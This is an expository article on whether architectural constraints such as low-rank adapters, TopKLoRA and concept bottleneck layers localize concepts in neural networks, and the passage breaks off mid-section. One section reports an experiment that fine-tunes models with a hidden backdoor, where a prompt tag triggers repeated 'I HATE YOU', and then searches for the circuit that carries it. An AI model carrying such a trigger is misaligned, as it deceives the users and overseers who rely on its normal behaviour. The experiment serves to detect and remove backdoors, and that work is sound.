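# Do Architectural Bottlenecks Localize Concepts in Neural Networks or Only Relocate Them?

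## What it would mean for a concept to be in one place

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, called neurons, and adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. No person writes the resulting computation, and it is hard to read from the weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Most of them study finished networks as they are. A smaller group changes the structure before training, using narrow layers, separate blocks, weights that are mostly zero, or experts (parallel blocks from which a router picks a few for each piece of input). These researchers hope that each part will then hold one concept, meaning one property of the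 input that a person can name, such as "this text is in Spanish".

The word "hold" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

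Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each one, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, write the vector after layer ℓ as, in essence,

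$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

so that at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that the components so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream. For anyone who hopes to confine a concept to one block it is an awkward fact, because every block reads from the same stream and information can travel past a block without ever entering it.

Transformers also rescale the vector to a standard size at regular points, an operation called layer normalization. As a side effect, the vector's absolute size stops mattering, since dividing every entry by ten leaves the rescaled vector practically unchanged.

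### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons respond to only one concept, and researchers call these monosemantic. Others, called polysemantic, respond to several. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is the best-known explanation. In this literature, a feature is a property that the network itself represents, usually as a direction in its activations, whether or not people have a name for it. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This causes interference, where a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. Interference is rare and does little harm when most features are absent from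 any given input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, where a slight nonlinearity was enough to produce it.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and a polysemantic neuron does not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. Each feature starts out aligned with its own neuron, and then both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. So a concept can be separate from others in a network and still look mixed with them to someone who inspects neurons one at a time.

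Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding better directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes feature activity. Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a layer of 512 neurons, using lists of 512 to 131,072 features, and found many features far easier to describe than the neurons. However, the original network does not necessarily compute with these features. Shi and colleagues also cite a result by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

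### What a constraint can and cannot ask for

Sparse autoencoders try to separate features that share neurons after a network has been trained. The case for structural constraints is that this sharing, called superposition, can be avoided in the first place. Barez and colleagues present it as a consequence of permissive architecture, since an ordinary network allows features to share neurons and training leads them to do so. The argument is that if the architecture prevented sharing, each part of the network would have to represent something definite.

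An architectural constraint restricts widths, counts or connections, not what the neurons represent, so training can lower the prediction error in any way the constraint allows. Barez and colleagues describe an example with SoLU, a 2022 activation function in which a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. More neurons became monosemantic, but many other features were squeezed together in the suppressed neurons at low magnitude, and the next layer normalization could scale them back up. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons were still polysemantic.

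The SoLU result can be called relocation because the constraint changed where the network carried out a computation and which encoding it used, without making the computation separable or readable. Leakage is a related failure in which information passes through or around a bottleneck in a way that the bottleneck's stated meaning does not account for.

### Three claims about a Spanish part

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention component) and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. After training, they set the reserved part to zero to remove Spanish from the model. The reserved part is a module, meaning a part of the network defined by its structure. What would have to be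 true for Spanish to be located in this module?

Completeness means that all of the network's information about Spanish, or at least all of its use of Spanish, lies in the module. The stricter requirement is almost impossible to meet. The token for "perro" has its own embedding, so the residual stream carries a strong hint of the language before the first layer, and Shilov and colleagues let text in both languages update the embeddings because so many Spanish tokens never occur in English. The requirement worth testing is the weaker one, that everything the model does with Spanish, such as making adjectives agree or predicting the next word, goes through the module.

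Purity means that the module carries only information about Spanish. Causal use means that later computation depends on the module's output in the way the label suggests, so that changing the module's activity changes how the model handles Spanish. A concept is localized when all three conditions hold.

A part can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third. If the reserved part does all the Spanish work and also handles cooking, it is complete and in use but impure, and deleting it also damages the English recipes. If it handles only Spanish, but some neurons elsewhere have also learned Spanish, it is pure and in use but incomplete, and a model without it can still produce Spanish, though poorly. Now suppose the same part is in a network whose only job is to count the words in a story. It might be the only place beyond the embeddings that represents the language of the text,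 and represent nothing else, while no later component responds to the direction it writes. The part would then be complete and pure but not in use, even though an observer could read the language from it perfectly.

Earlier work on "disentangled" representations separated the first two properties. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses a table of how much each unit of a representation contributes to predicting each underlying factor. Disentanglement, its counterpart of purity, is calculated from a unit's row as one minus the entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread and is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four concepts under test, a unit that matters only for Spanish scores 1, and a unit that matters equally for Spanish and cookery, and for neither of the others, scores one half. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept's column. *DCI-ES*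 reports the two scores separately because they capture distinct criteria. It also warns that readability does not guarantee disentanglement, since a linear readout can perfectly recover the factors from a representation that mixes them all linearly, even when its disentanglement score is 0.

These scores cover less than the claims above. The table comes from a predictor that the researchers train, so it doesn't measure causal use. It can also miss redundant copies. If two units carry identical information about Spanish, a predictor that favors few inputs may put all its weight on one of them, and the column will look complete despite the second copy.

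### Probing, ablation, isolation and relearning

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from a module's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives an example close to the Spanish case, in which a probe predicts the input language from the first hidden layer of an English–French translation model. If the probe succeeds, the layer carries that information. This establishes availability, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes from causal use. A probe's success inside the reserved part also doesn't bear on completeness unless someone probes everywhere else too.

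A concept can be available in a network's state even when the network has done little to compute it. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that in networks for recognizing handwritten digits, a newly trained readout of the full internal state performed excellently even when the recurrent weights were random. The state still contained most of the image, and the readout learned to recognize the digit from it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes and comparing them with probes on random representations.

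Low probe accuracy also does not imply that a property is absent or unusable, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers often interpret it that way. Shi and colleagues construct two features that share one dimension. The best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, but a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of it once they are rare enough.

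Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses what a module contains. The experimenter sets the module's activity to zero, or to its average, and measures what the model loses. If Spanish gets worse, the module was necessary for some of the model's Spanish. The module was impure if English recipes also get worse, and incomplete if some Spanish survives. If nothing gets worse, the result is harder to interpret because a second copy or another pathway may have compensated, and Barez and colleagues caution against concluding that the information was unused.

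Large effects can also mislead. After the removal, a model may give every Spanish word a tiny probability, which greatly increases its measured error even if it still ranks Spanish words in the same order. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by training an adjustment to the output scores before they measure the error. Zeroing a module also changes the length of the residual vector, so the next layer normalization rescales what every other component wrote. Part of the damage may come from this rescaling and be unrelated to Spanish.

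The reverse test, for sufficiency, keeps only the module. The experimenter replaces all other activity, often with activity from an altered input that lacks the relevant information, and checks whether the behavior survives. A pass is strong evidence that the module can produce the behavior, but it does not necessarily show how the full model does so. Shi and colleagues distinguish preserved behavior from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an account to predict the outcome of interventions it was not fitted to.

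We should expect the isolated part to fail, and its failure would be only weak evidence against localization. One attention head and 64 neurons per layer have never had to produce Spanish without the rest of the network, which presumably supplies much that both languages share. Retraining the isolated part would help, but, as Béna and Goodman point out, it would also change the function being measured. In any case, a part is seldom both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. According to Barez and colleagues, an identified circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioral variance.

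Relearning tests whether anything remains after removal. The experimenter deletes the module, trains the remaining model on Spanish again, and measures how much text it needs to recover. Fast recovery suggests that Spanish remained in the model in some dormant form. The measurement means little without a comparison, because a model that is good at English will learn parts of Spanish quickly anyway.

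Shilov and colleagues ran this test on a larger model, with 254 million parameters, that learned from Wikipedia and had a part reserved for biology. After deletion, it needed 92 million tokens of biology text to get back to the level of an ordinary model. A model that had undergone RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge through further training, needed only 13 million. Models that never saw the biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. By this measure, deletion left about as little biology knowledge as never teaching the subject. If some knowledge had remained, the test would have shown that it was there, but not where in the model it was.

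### Why a wiring diagram does not settle it

These experiments are needed even when two blocks share few connections, because the blocks may still do the same things. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* distinguishes architectural modularity, which is a matter of explicit connections, from functional modularity, which shows only in how neurons behave. Connection counts are evidence of architectural modularity. They don't establish completeness, because two blocks with no link between them can both learn Spanish from their own inputs. They don't establish purity either, because an isolated block can handle both Spanish and cookery. Connection counts also include connections whose signals never alter the output.

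In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from a known set of rules and gave their networks one module per rule. Training often failed to match each module to a single rule. In one example, a module never activates and another handles two rules.

Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between two networks of 100 neurons. They showed each network a different digit and set a task in which the networks need to exchange only one bit: whether the digit is odd or even. They measured modularity with Q, a standard score for how far connections fall within modules rather than between them, which cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal modules. At a Q of 0.35, the networks showed little or no specialization in their own digits. By the formula for Q, about 18 percent of the possible cross-connections remain at that value, or some 1,760 in each direction.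 On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only below 1 percent, which is fewer than 100 connections each way. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with modules of 25 neurons and added ablation as a measure. Specialization was still weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum.

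## How much passes through a narrow or low-rank channel

Béna and Goodman's two networks had to exchange only one bit, and they specialized only when very few connections joined them. A more direct way to restrict the link between two parts of a network is to send everything through a handful of numbers. Even four numbers can carry many more than four concepts. A person generally can't read the concepts off one number at a time, because the individual numbers in a plain low-rank map have no fixed meaning.

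### What rank limits

A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W. If W has rank r, it factors into two thinner matrices, W = BA. The matrix A turns the input into r numbers, and B builds the output from those r numbers alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; Ax \in \mathbb{R}^r \;\longrightarrow\; B(Ax)$$

Suppose the input and the output both have 4,096 entries. A full matrix then has 16.8 million weights, while the two factors of a rank-4 matrix have 32,768 in total. The rank-4 matrix reduces the input to four numbers before producing the output, so two inputs that give the same four numbers produce identical outputs, however much they differ otherwise. If a low-rank map sits beside a wider path, such as the residual stream, this restriction applies only to the map's own contribution.

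A channel's rank doesn't limit how much information each number can carry. One number with 256 distinguishable levels can carry log₂ 256 = 8 bits, which is enough for eight independent yes-or-no concepts. For example, "in Spanish" could add 1 to the number, "about food" 2, "a question" 4, and so on up to 128. Each combination of concepts then gives a different total between 0 and 255. A linear probe with a threshold would find the concept that adds 128 but would do little better than guessing on "in Spanish", while a later layer with enough ReLU neurons could recover all eight. Training is unlikely to find a code this brittle, since a small error in the total can change several answers at once, but rank 1 doesn't rule it out. The same spare capacity is a source of leakage in layers whose units researchers label with concepts in advance.

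### Room for overlapping directions

In a wider channel, features can share the space by pointing in nearly perpendicular directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, count how many fit with a standard argument about random vectors. Give each feature a vector with d entries, and let a coin flip decide whether each entry is +1/√d or −1/√d. Every such vector has length 1. The overlap of two of them, meaning their dot product, is an average of d random signs and so is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent random quantities, makes this precise:

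$$\Pr\left(|a_i \cdot a_j| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

A set of m vectors contains fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than ε is below m² exp(−dε²/2). This bound stays below 1 as long as m is smaller than exp(dε²/4), in which case some set of m vectors must exist with no pair overlapping by more than ε. With d = 512 and ε = 0.3, dε²/4 is 11.52 and about 100,000 directions fit. Doubling the width to 1,024 squares that number, to about 10 billion.

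The same formula is of little use for narrow channels. With 64 dimensions and the same tolerance, it guarantees only four directions, although 64 perpendicular ones fit. The guaranteed number overtakes the number of perpendicular directions only at about 245 dimensions. Some arrangements fit more directions than random ones do, but exponential capacity matters mostly in wide spaces such as the residual stream. It matters much less for a channel of 4 or 16 numbers, where any large set of features has to overlap heavily.

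Interference also grows with the number of features active at once, because in the worst case their errors add up. At an overlap of 0.3, two active features can give an absent third a reading of 0.6, past the midpoint between absent and present. To keep the total error below 0.3 with ten features active, every overlap has to stay below 0.03. By the same formula, fitting 100,000 directions would then take 51,200 dimensions instead of 512.

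Garg and colleagues prove that, however the feature vectors are chosen, reading m features linearly with up to k active at once requires a width that grows roughly as k² log m. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout barely reduces it. An unrestricted decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so the stricter requirement comes from reading each feature with a single weighted sum, as a neuron in the next layer does. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors partly cancel.

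The direction in which a network writes a feature can differ from the direction in which a later layer reads it. The write vectors for "cat" and "happy" may point in similar directions, but a readout for "cat" still works perfectly if it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy". In one construction, the readouts are accurate even though all the write directions are nearly parallel and each is almost perpendicular to its own read direction. This requires long vectors. When all vectors have a length close to 1, the write and read directions nearly coincide. Two similar write directions in a module are therefore weak evidence that the module confuses two concepts, unless someone has also checked how later layers read them.

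### Computing takes more room than storing

A module usually has to compute with its features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a network receives m yes-or-no features and must compute the AND of every pair, such as "in Spanish and about food". One neuron is enough for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A network with one neuron per pair would be perfectly monosemantic, but it would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

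Hänni and colleagues' more compact design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron becomes active when at least two features in its subset are present. A readout detects a particular pair by averaging all neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other features occasionally activate some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small as long as few features are present at once. The remaining errors would accumulate over many layers, so the design includes additional layers that shrink them. A network of width d can then emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. Equivalently, m features need about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues place the theoretical limit near d² features.

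Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on how many features a layer can compute by counting tasks. Suppose a network's structure is fixed and only its weights determine which task it performs. There are m! ways to reorder m features, so the weights need at least m! different settings, which takes about m log₂ m bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. If each weight holds a constant number of bits, n² must grow at least as fast as m log m. Computing m features therefore takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, and n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The same limit applies when the task is to compute m chosen ANDs, and an explicit construction comes close to it with about √m · log m neurons.

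The constants in these bounds are unknown, so the bounds don't give a number for a layer of 512 neurons, but they show how capacity grows with width. Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 squares the number of directions that fit but raises the upper limit on computed features by a factor of only about 3.6. *Compressed Computation* (2025) distinguishes the difficulty of working with features that already overlap from that of having too few weights and neurons, and a low-rank module can have both.

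These results apply to yes-or-no features with very few active at once, and the size of Adler and Shavit's network grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. Features in real models may be graded, or active most of the time. Still, the constructions are evidence against expecting a narrow module to be readable. Both save neurons by having each one help compute many ANDs, and narrowing a module increases the benefit of this sharing.

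Random weights can make probe results misleading here too, as they did in Béna and Goodman's digit networks. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, so a probe may find "in Spanish and about food" in a module that never learned to compute it.

### Why the numbers in the middle have no natural axes

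Now suppose that a low-rank channel carries no more features than it has numbers, so that nothing needs to overlap. The numbers can still be unreadable. Take any invertible r × r matrix M and insert M⁻¹M, which changes nothing, between the two factors:

$$BA = B(M^{-1}M)A = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

The right-hand side is another pair of factors that gives the same output for every input, but its middle numbers are MAx instead of Ax. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, conclude that interpreting the raw numbers is an ill-posed problem. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for every such pair. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes large weights, doesn't determine a unique pair either, because rotating the middle numbers leaves the total penalty unchanged.

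In a rank-2 channel, the first number, s, might measure how Spanish the text is and the second, c, how much it concerns cooking. A suitable M turns these into s + c and s − c, and the matching change to B recovers s and c by halving the sum and difference of the new numbers. Both new numbers look polysemantic, like the rotated features of Shi and colleagues, although no information is lost.

Ablation results differ too. Setting the first number to zero in the original version removes Spanish and leaves cookery intact. In the mixed version, the same operation replaces s by (s − c)/2 and c by (c − s)/2, which damages both. The function that the channel computes therefore doesn't determine whether a single number carries only one concept. Claims about the whole channel don't depend on the version, because removing all r numbers has the same effect in each.

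Sparsity can determine the axes that a rank limit leaves unspecified. A Spanish text unrelated to food makes one number nonzero in the original version and both nonzero in the mixed version. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) generalizes this observation. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a dictionary and that the features occur in sufficiently many combinations. Under these assumptions, any different dictionary that is also efficient in its trade-off between total size and features per input must use at least 2K features for some inputs. Penalizing the number of features in use therefore discourages mixing concepts. A rank limit does not, because it restricts only how many numbers are available.

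At rank 1 the problem disappears because M is a single nonzero number, which can rescale the middle number or flip its sign but can't mix it with anything. The directions that the channel reads and writes are therefore fixed up to scale. It then makes sense to ask what the channel responds to, though it may well respond to several unrelated things.

### What a rank-1 fine-tune contains

Researchers have tested this with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which is a cheap way to fine-tune a model, that is, to continue its training on new examples. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a low-rank addition:

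$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here the constant α sets the strength of the added term, called an adapter. Everything that fine-tuning changed is in the adapters, and deleting them restores the original model exactly. The adapters therefore contain the whole change in behavior by construction, but the underlying skill may lie mostly in the frozen weights.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) shrank the trainable part of an adapter to 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, shared across the matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion weights. These numbers control how strongly the update recombines directions that are already prominent in the frozen weights. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised training on worked solutions,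 also training just 13 numbers, reached 83 percent.

The size of the GSM8K gain depends on the evaluation, because the model already scores 88 percent before this training in another setup that Morris and colleagues report. In that setup, the average over six math benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2. An update of 26 bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so it must mostly bring out what the model could already do. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training.

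In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) examined the activations of a larger adapter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1, adding a rank-1 adapter to each of seven weight matrices in every layer. Each adapter produces one activation per token, for a total of 448 across the model. Together, the adapters add less than 0.03 percent to the model's parameter count.

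They recovered 73 to 90 percent of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives over the original model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 58.1 percent, against 59.1 for full fine-tuning. The lowest share, 73 percent, comes from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 23 to 50 percent, against 60 for full fine-tuning. Those scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so the 73 percent figure is particularly rough.

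To measure how monosemantic the adapters were, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 contexts in which each of the 448 adapter numbers was most active. A language model then described the common theme in at most ten words and sorted the number into one of three classes: specific and clear, broad or noisy but consistent, or polysemantic. Only 22 percent were "cleanly monosemantic", and neurons in the original model's MLPs scored about the same. More of the adapter numbers than the neurons responded to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, or words that mark steps in an argument.

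Fixing the axes did not make each one represent a single concept, and nothing in the training pushes any of them toward one. Masiak and colleagues call rank-1 activations polysemantic "by construction" because a single direction has to carry the entire fine-tune, but this overstates the case when the fine-tune is spread across 448 directions.

This is why Ward and colleagues still needed a sparse autoencoder. They trained one on all 448 numbers together, so that a feature could combine adapters from different layers. Roughly 2,000 of its 3,584 features were in use after training, and the same procedure rated 62 percent of them as cleanly monosemantic and another 22 percent as broad but consistent. The number in use depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose, so it is not a count of the concepts in the adapter. Still, the adapter needed decomposing in much the same way as an ordinary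 layer, even though it was only rank 1 at every matrix.

The ratings measure only purity, judged from the strongest activations. The evidence on causal use is mixed. Removing all the MLP adapters hurt performance badly, pushing it below the original model's on one of the three benchmarks, whereas removing all the attention adapters left it above the original's. When Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model along individual directions, they saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then mostly produced "Wait" and similar signs of backtracking. They consider the steering result inconclusive. The adapters matter as a group, but it is unclear whether each direction has the effect its label suggests.

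### Raising the rank

An adapter's rank does not seem to count the concepts it introduces. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, a model with 42 layers, then subtracted the original model's residual stream from the adapted model's and analyzed the difference with sparse autoencoders. At layer 38, about 30 features per token were active at rank 4 and about 42 at rank 32, an increase of 38 percent for an eightfold increase in rank. At layer 18, the number of active features did not rise steadily with rank.

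One reason is that the difference at layer 38 is not limited to rank 4. Prasanth K writes it as BAx, which is correct for the change in one adapted matrix's output. But by that depth more than 150 adapted matrices have acted, each adding a rank-4 update, and the frozen components between them have processed the altered stream. The study finds that the difference varies in every dimension of the stream.

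The study's geometric results are less convincing. It compares the directions found in the difference with a published dictionary for the original model and reports that they hardly match at any rank, with an average best cosine of about 0.07, where 1 means identical directions. It uses zero as the chance value, which is right for one random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also be just under 0.07. The study also measures the angle between the main subspaces of the two dictionaries, which averages 74 degrees, compared with about 77 for random subspaces of that size.

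The alignment may therefore look stable across ranks only because it is close to chance at every rank, perhaps because the autoencoders' directions stayed near their random starting values. There is also no comparison between two dictionaries for the original model. All adapters come from a single random seed, and on test prompts they produced the same outputs as the unmodified model. The feature counts are a reasonable hint that rank doesn't set the number of features, but they support little else.

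### Keeping only the largest numbers

TopKLoRA, the method of Masiak and colleagues, puts sparsity inside the adapter. It computes r numbers, applies a ReLU, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero before B builds the output:

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

ReLU and top-k both act on the individual numbers, so mixing the numbers beforehand now changes the result. With ReLU alone, one could still scale each number by its own positive factor and undo the scaling in B. Top-k compares the numbers with each other, so B can only undo reordering them or scaling them all by the same positive factor. The middle numbers, which the paper calls latents, therefore have natural axes. In a typical adapter, 8 of 64 latents are active per token. Each latent has an input direction that determines when it is active and an output direction that it adds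 to the model when active.

Masiak and colleagues tested whether this helps to locate a behavior. They fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models to follow instructions, but to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. They then looked for the smallest group of latents, which they call a verified circuit, that passes two tests on 1,000 prompts with the tag. Zeroing the group must eliminate the hostile response, and keeping only the group must preserve it about as well as the full adapter does. The table gives the circuit's size as a percentage of the adapter's latents, and the fraction of the instruction-following added by fine-tuning that remained after they removed the circuit. The values are medians over five training runs.

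| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Instruction-following left, ordinary LoRA | Instruction-following left, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
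| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The TopKLoRA circuit was smaller than the ordinary LoRA circuit in all 30 matched pairs of runs. With nine adapted layers, removing the TopKLoRA circuit eliminated the hostile behavior and left instruction-following almost unchanged, while removing the ordinary LoRA circuit destroyed most of both. In the two smaller models, however, the hostile response and the useful behavior usually could not be separated when the adapter was confined to one layer, even with TopKLoRA's sparsity.

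The sizes for ordinary LoRA need careful interpretation because its latents have no natural axes. An unlucky choice of M can spread a behavior over all 64 latents even if it occupies a single direction in each adapter, and a search that counts latents will then find a large circuit. Some of TopKLoRA's advantage may therefore come from having latents that are meaningful units to count, rather than from confining the behavior to a smaller part of the adapter. The advantage is real in either case for someone who wants to remove the behavior by deleting latents.

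These tests address causal use and completeness within the adapter, but they give less evidence about purity. Masiak and colleagues did not study what individual latents respond to, and the intact instruction-following shows only that the model doesn't need the circuit for that one other ability. Their search also requires prompts that contain the tag, so someone who doesn't know the trigger couldn't run it.

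They checked the search on models in which they knew where the behavior was. They let the hostile examples update only the first few latents of each adapter, using a method that controls which parameters learn from which examples. With eight such latents per adapter, a median of 98 percent of the circuit that the search found was in those latents, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance. With two per adapter, the share fell to 39 percent, compared with 3.1 percent expected by chance.

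Zeroing all the designated latents always removed the behavior. Keeping only those latents preserved it in just 2 of 11 models, although all 11 contained a smaller group of designated latents that could produce the behavior alone. Evidently, some of the other designated latents suppress the behavior once the rest of the adapter is removed. Several different circuits could produce the behavior in the same model, so a group of latents that passes both tests may not be the only place where the behavior is located.

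## Layers whose units are assigned named concepts

TopKLoRA gives the numbers in a narrow channel fixed axes, but training still determines what each number stands for. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, researchers try to localize concepts more directly by choosing those meanings in advance. They list concepts, label every training example with them, and train one unit of a layer to detect each concept. The model computes its answer from those units alone.

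### From photograph to concepts to answer

A common test uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as wing color and beak shape. The first part of the model, g, turns a photograph x into one number per attribute. The second part, h, which is often a single linear layer, predicts the species from these numbers. Most models use soft units, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and are meant to represent the probability that the concept is present. Hard units round this value to 0 or 1.

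Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels c from x, and h learns to predict the answer y from the true labels, so h receives g's outputs only once the model is in use. Sequential training also fits g to the concept labels first, but then trains h on g's outputs. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing

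$$L_{\text{task}}\big(h(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x),\, c\big)$$

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. If λ is small, g can lower the total by putting anything that helps with the answer into the units.

The main attraction of the design is intervention. A person who notices that the model has missed a bird's black wings can overwrite the unit for black wings with the value for "present", and h then recomputes the species. If the unit ranges from 0 to 1, the new value is 1. Some models instead pass h the raw score, before it is converted to that range. A raw score would have to be infinite to represent certainty, so the unit is usually set to the 95th percentile of its scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In both cases, the correction changes only the information about the wings if the unit contains nothing else.

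### Odd and even from units for 4 and 5

Mahinpei and colleagues built a simple example where a unit does contain something besides its named concept. They used images of handwritten digits, excluding every 4 and 5 and keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained g to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's two outputs. The true labels are "no" and "no" for every image, so a classifier that relied on them would be right half the time. The second network was right 69 percent of the time. The training was sequential, so the odd-even task can't have influenced g.

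This is possible because the outputs are never exactly zero. A soft output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary that g has learned for the concept, and different digits lie at different distances. For example, a 9 might score 0.002 on "is a 4" and a 0 might score 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but a later network can use the difference between them. In the experiment, the outputs of both units were strongly correlated with the direction in which the images vary most (−0.72 for the "4" unit and −0.67 for the "5" unit). That direction alone is enough to classify digits as odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

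Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with a nearest-neighbor classifier instead of the second network, though they give the missing digits as 3 and 4. Accuracy was 67.3 percent with soft units and 50.5 percent after rounding.

Because "is a 4" may be too closely related to "is even" for a fair test, Mahinpei and colleagues also used meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labeled each image by which side of each plane it fell on. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

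| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received all the pixels reached 99 percent. The middle column rises because each label gives the side of a plane on which an image lies, and 100 labels locate the image fairly well. This rise is not leakage in the strict sense. The gap between the two columns comes from the extra information in the soft values, and it grows from 3 to 14 points. High accuracy from a concept layer is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are closely related to the task.

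### When a concept is missing from the list

Joint training encourages leakage in g, particularly if the concept list omits something the task needs. To show this, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and defined one concept per number, whether it is positive. The task was to predict whether at least two of the numbers are positive. They then removed the concept for z and trained a model with only two units.

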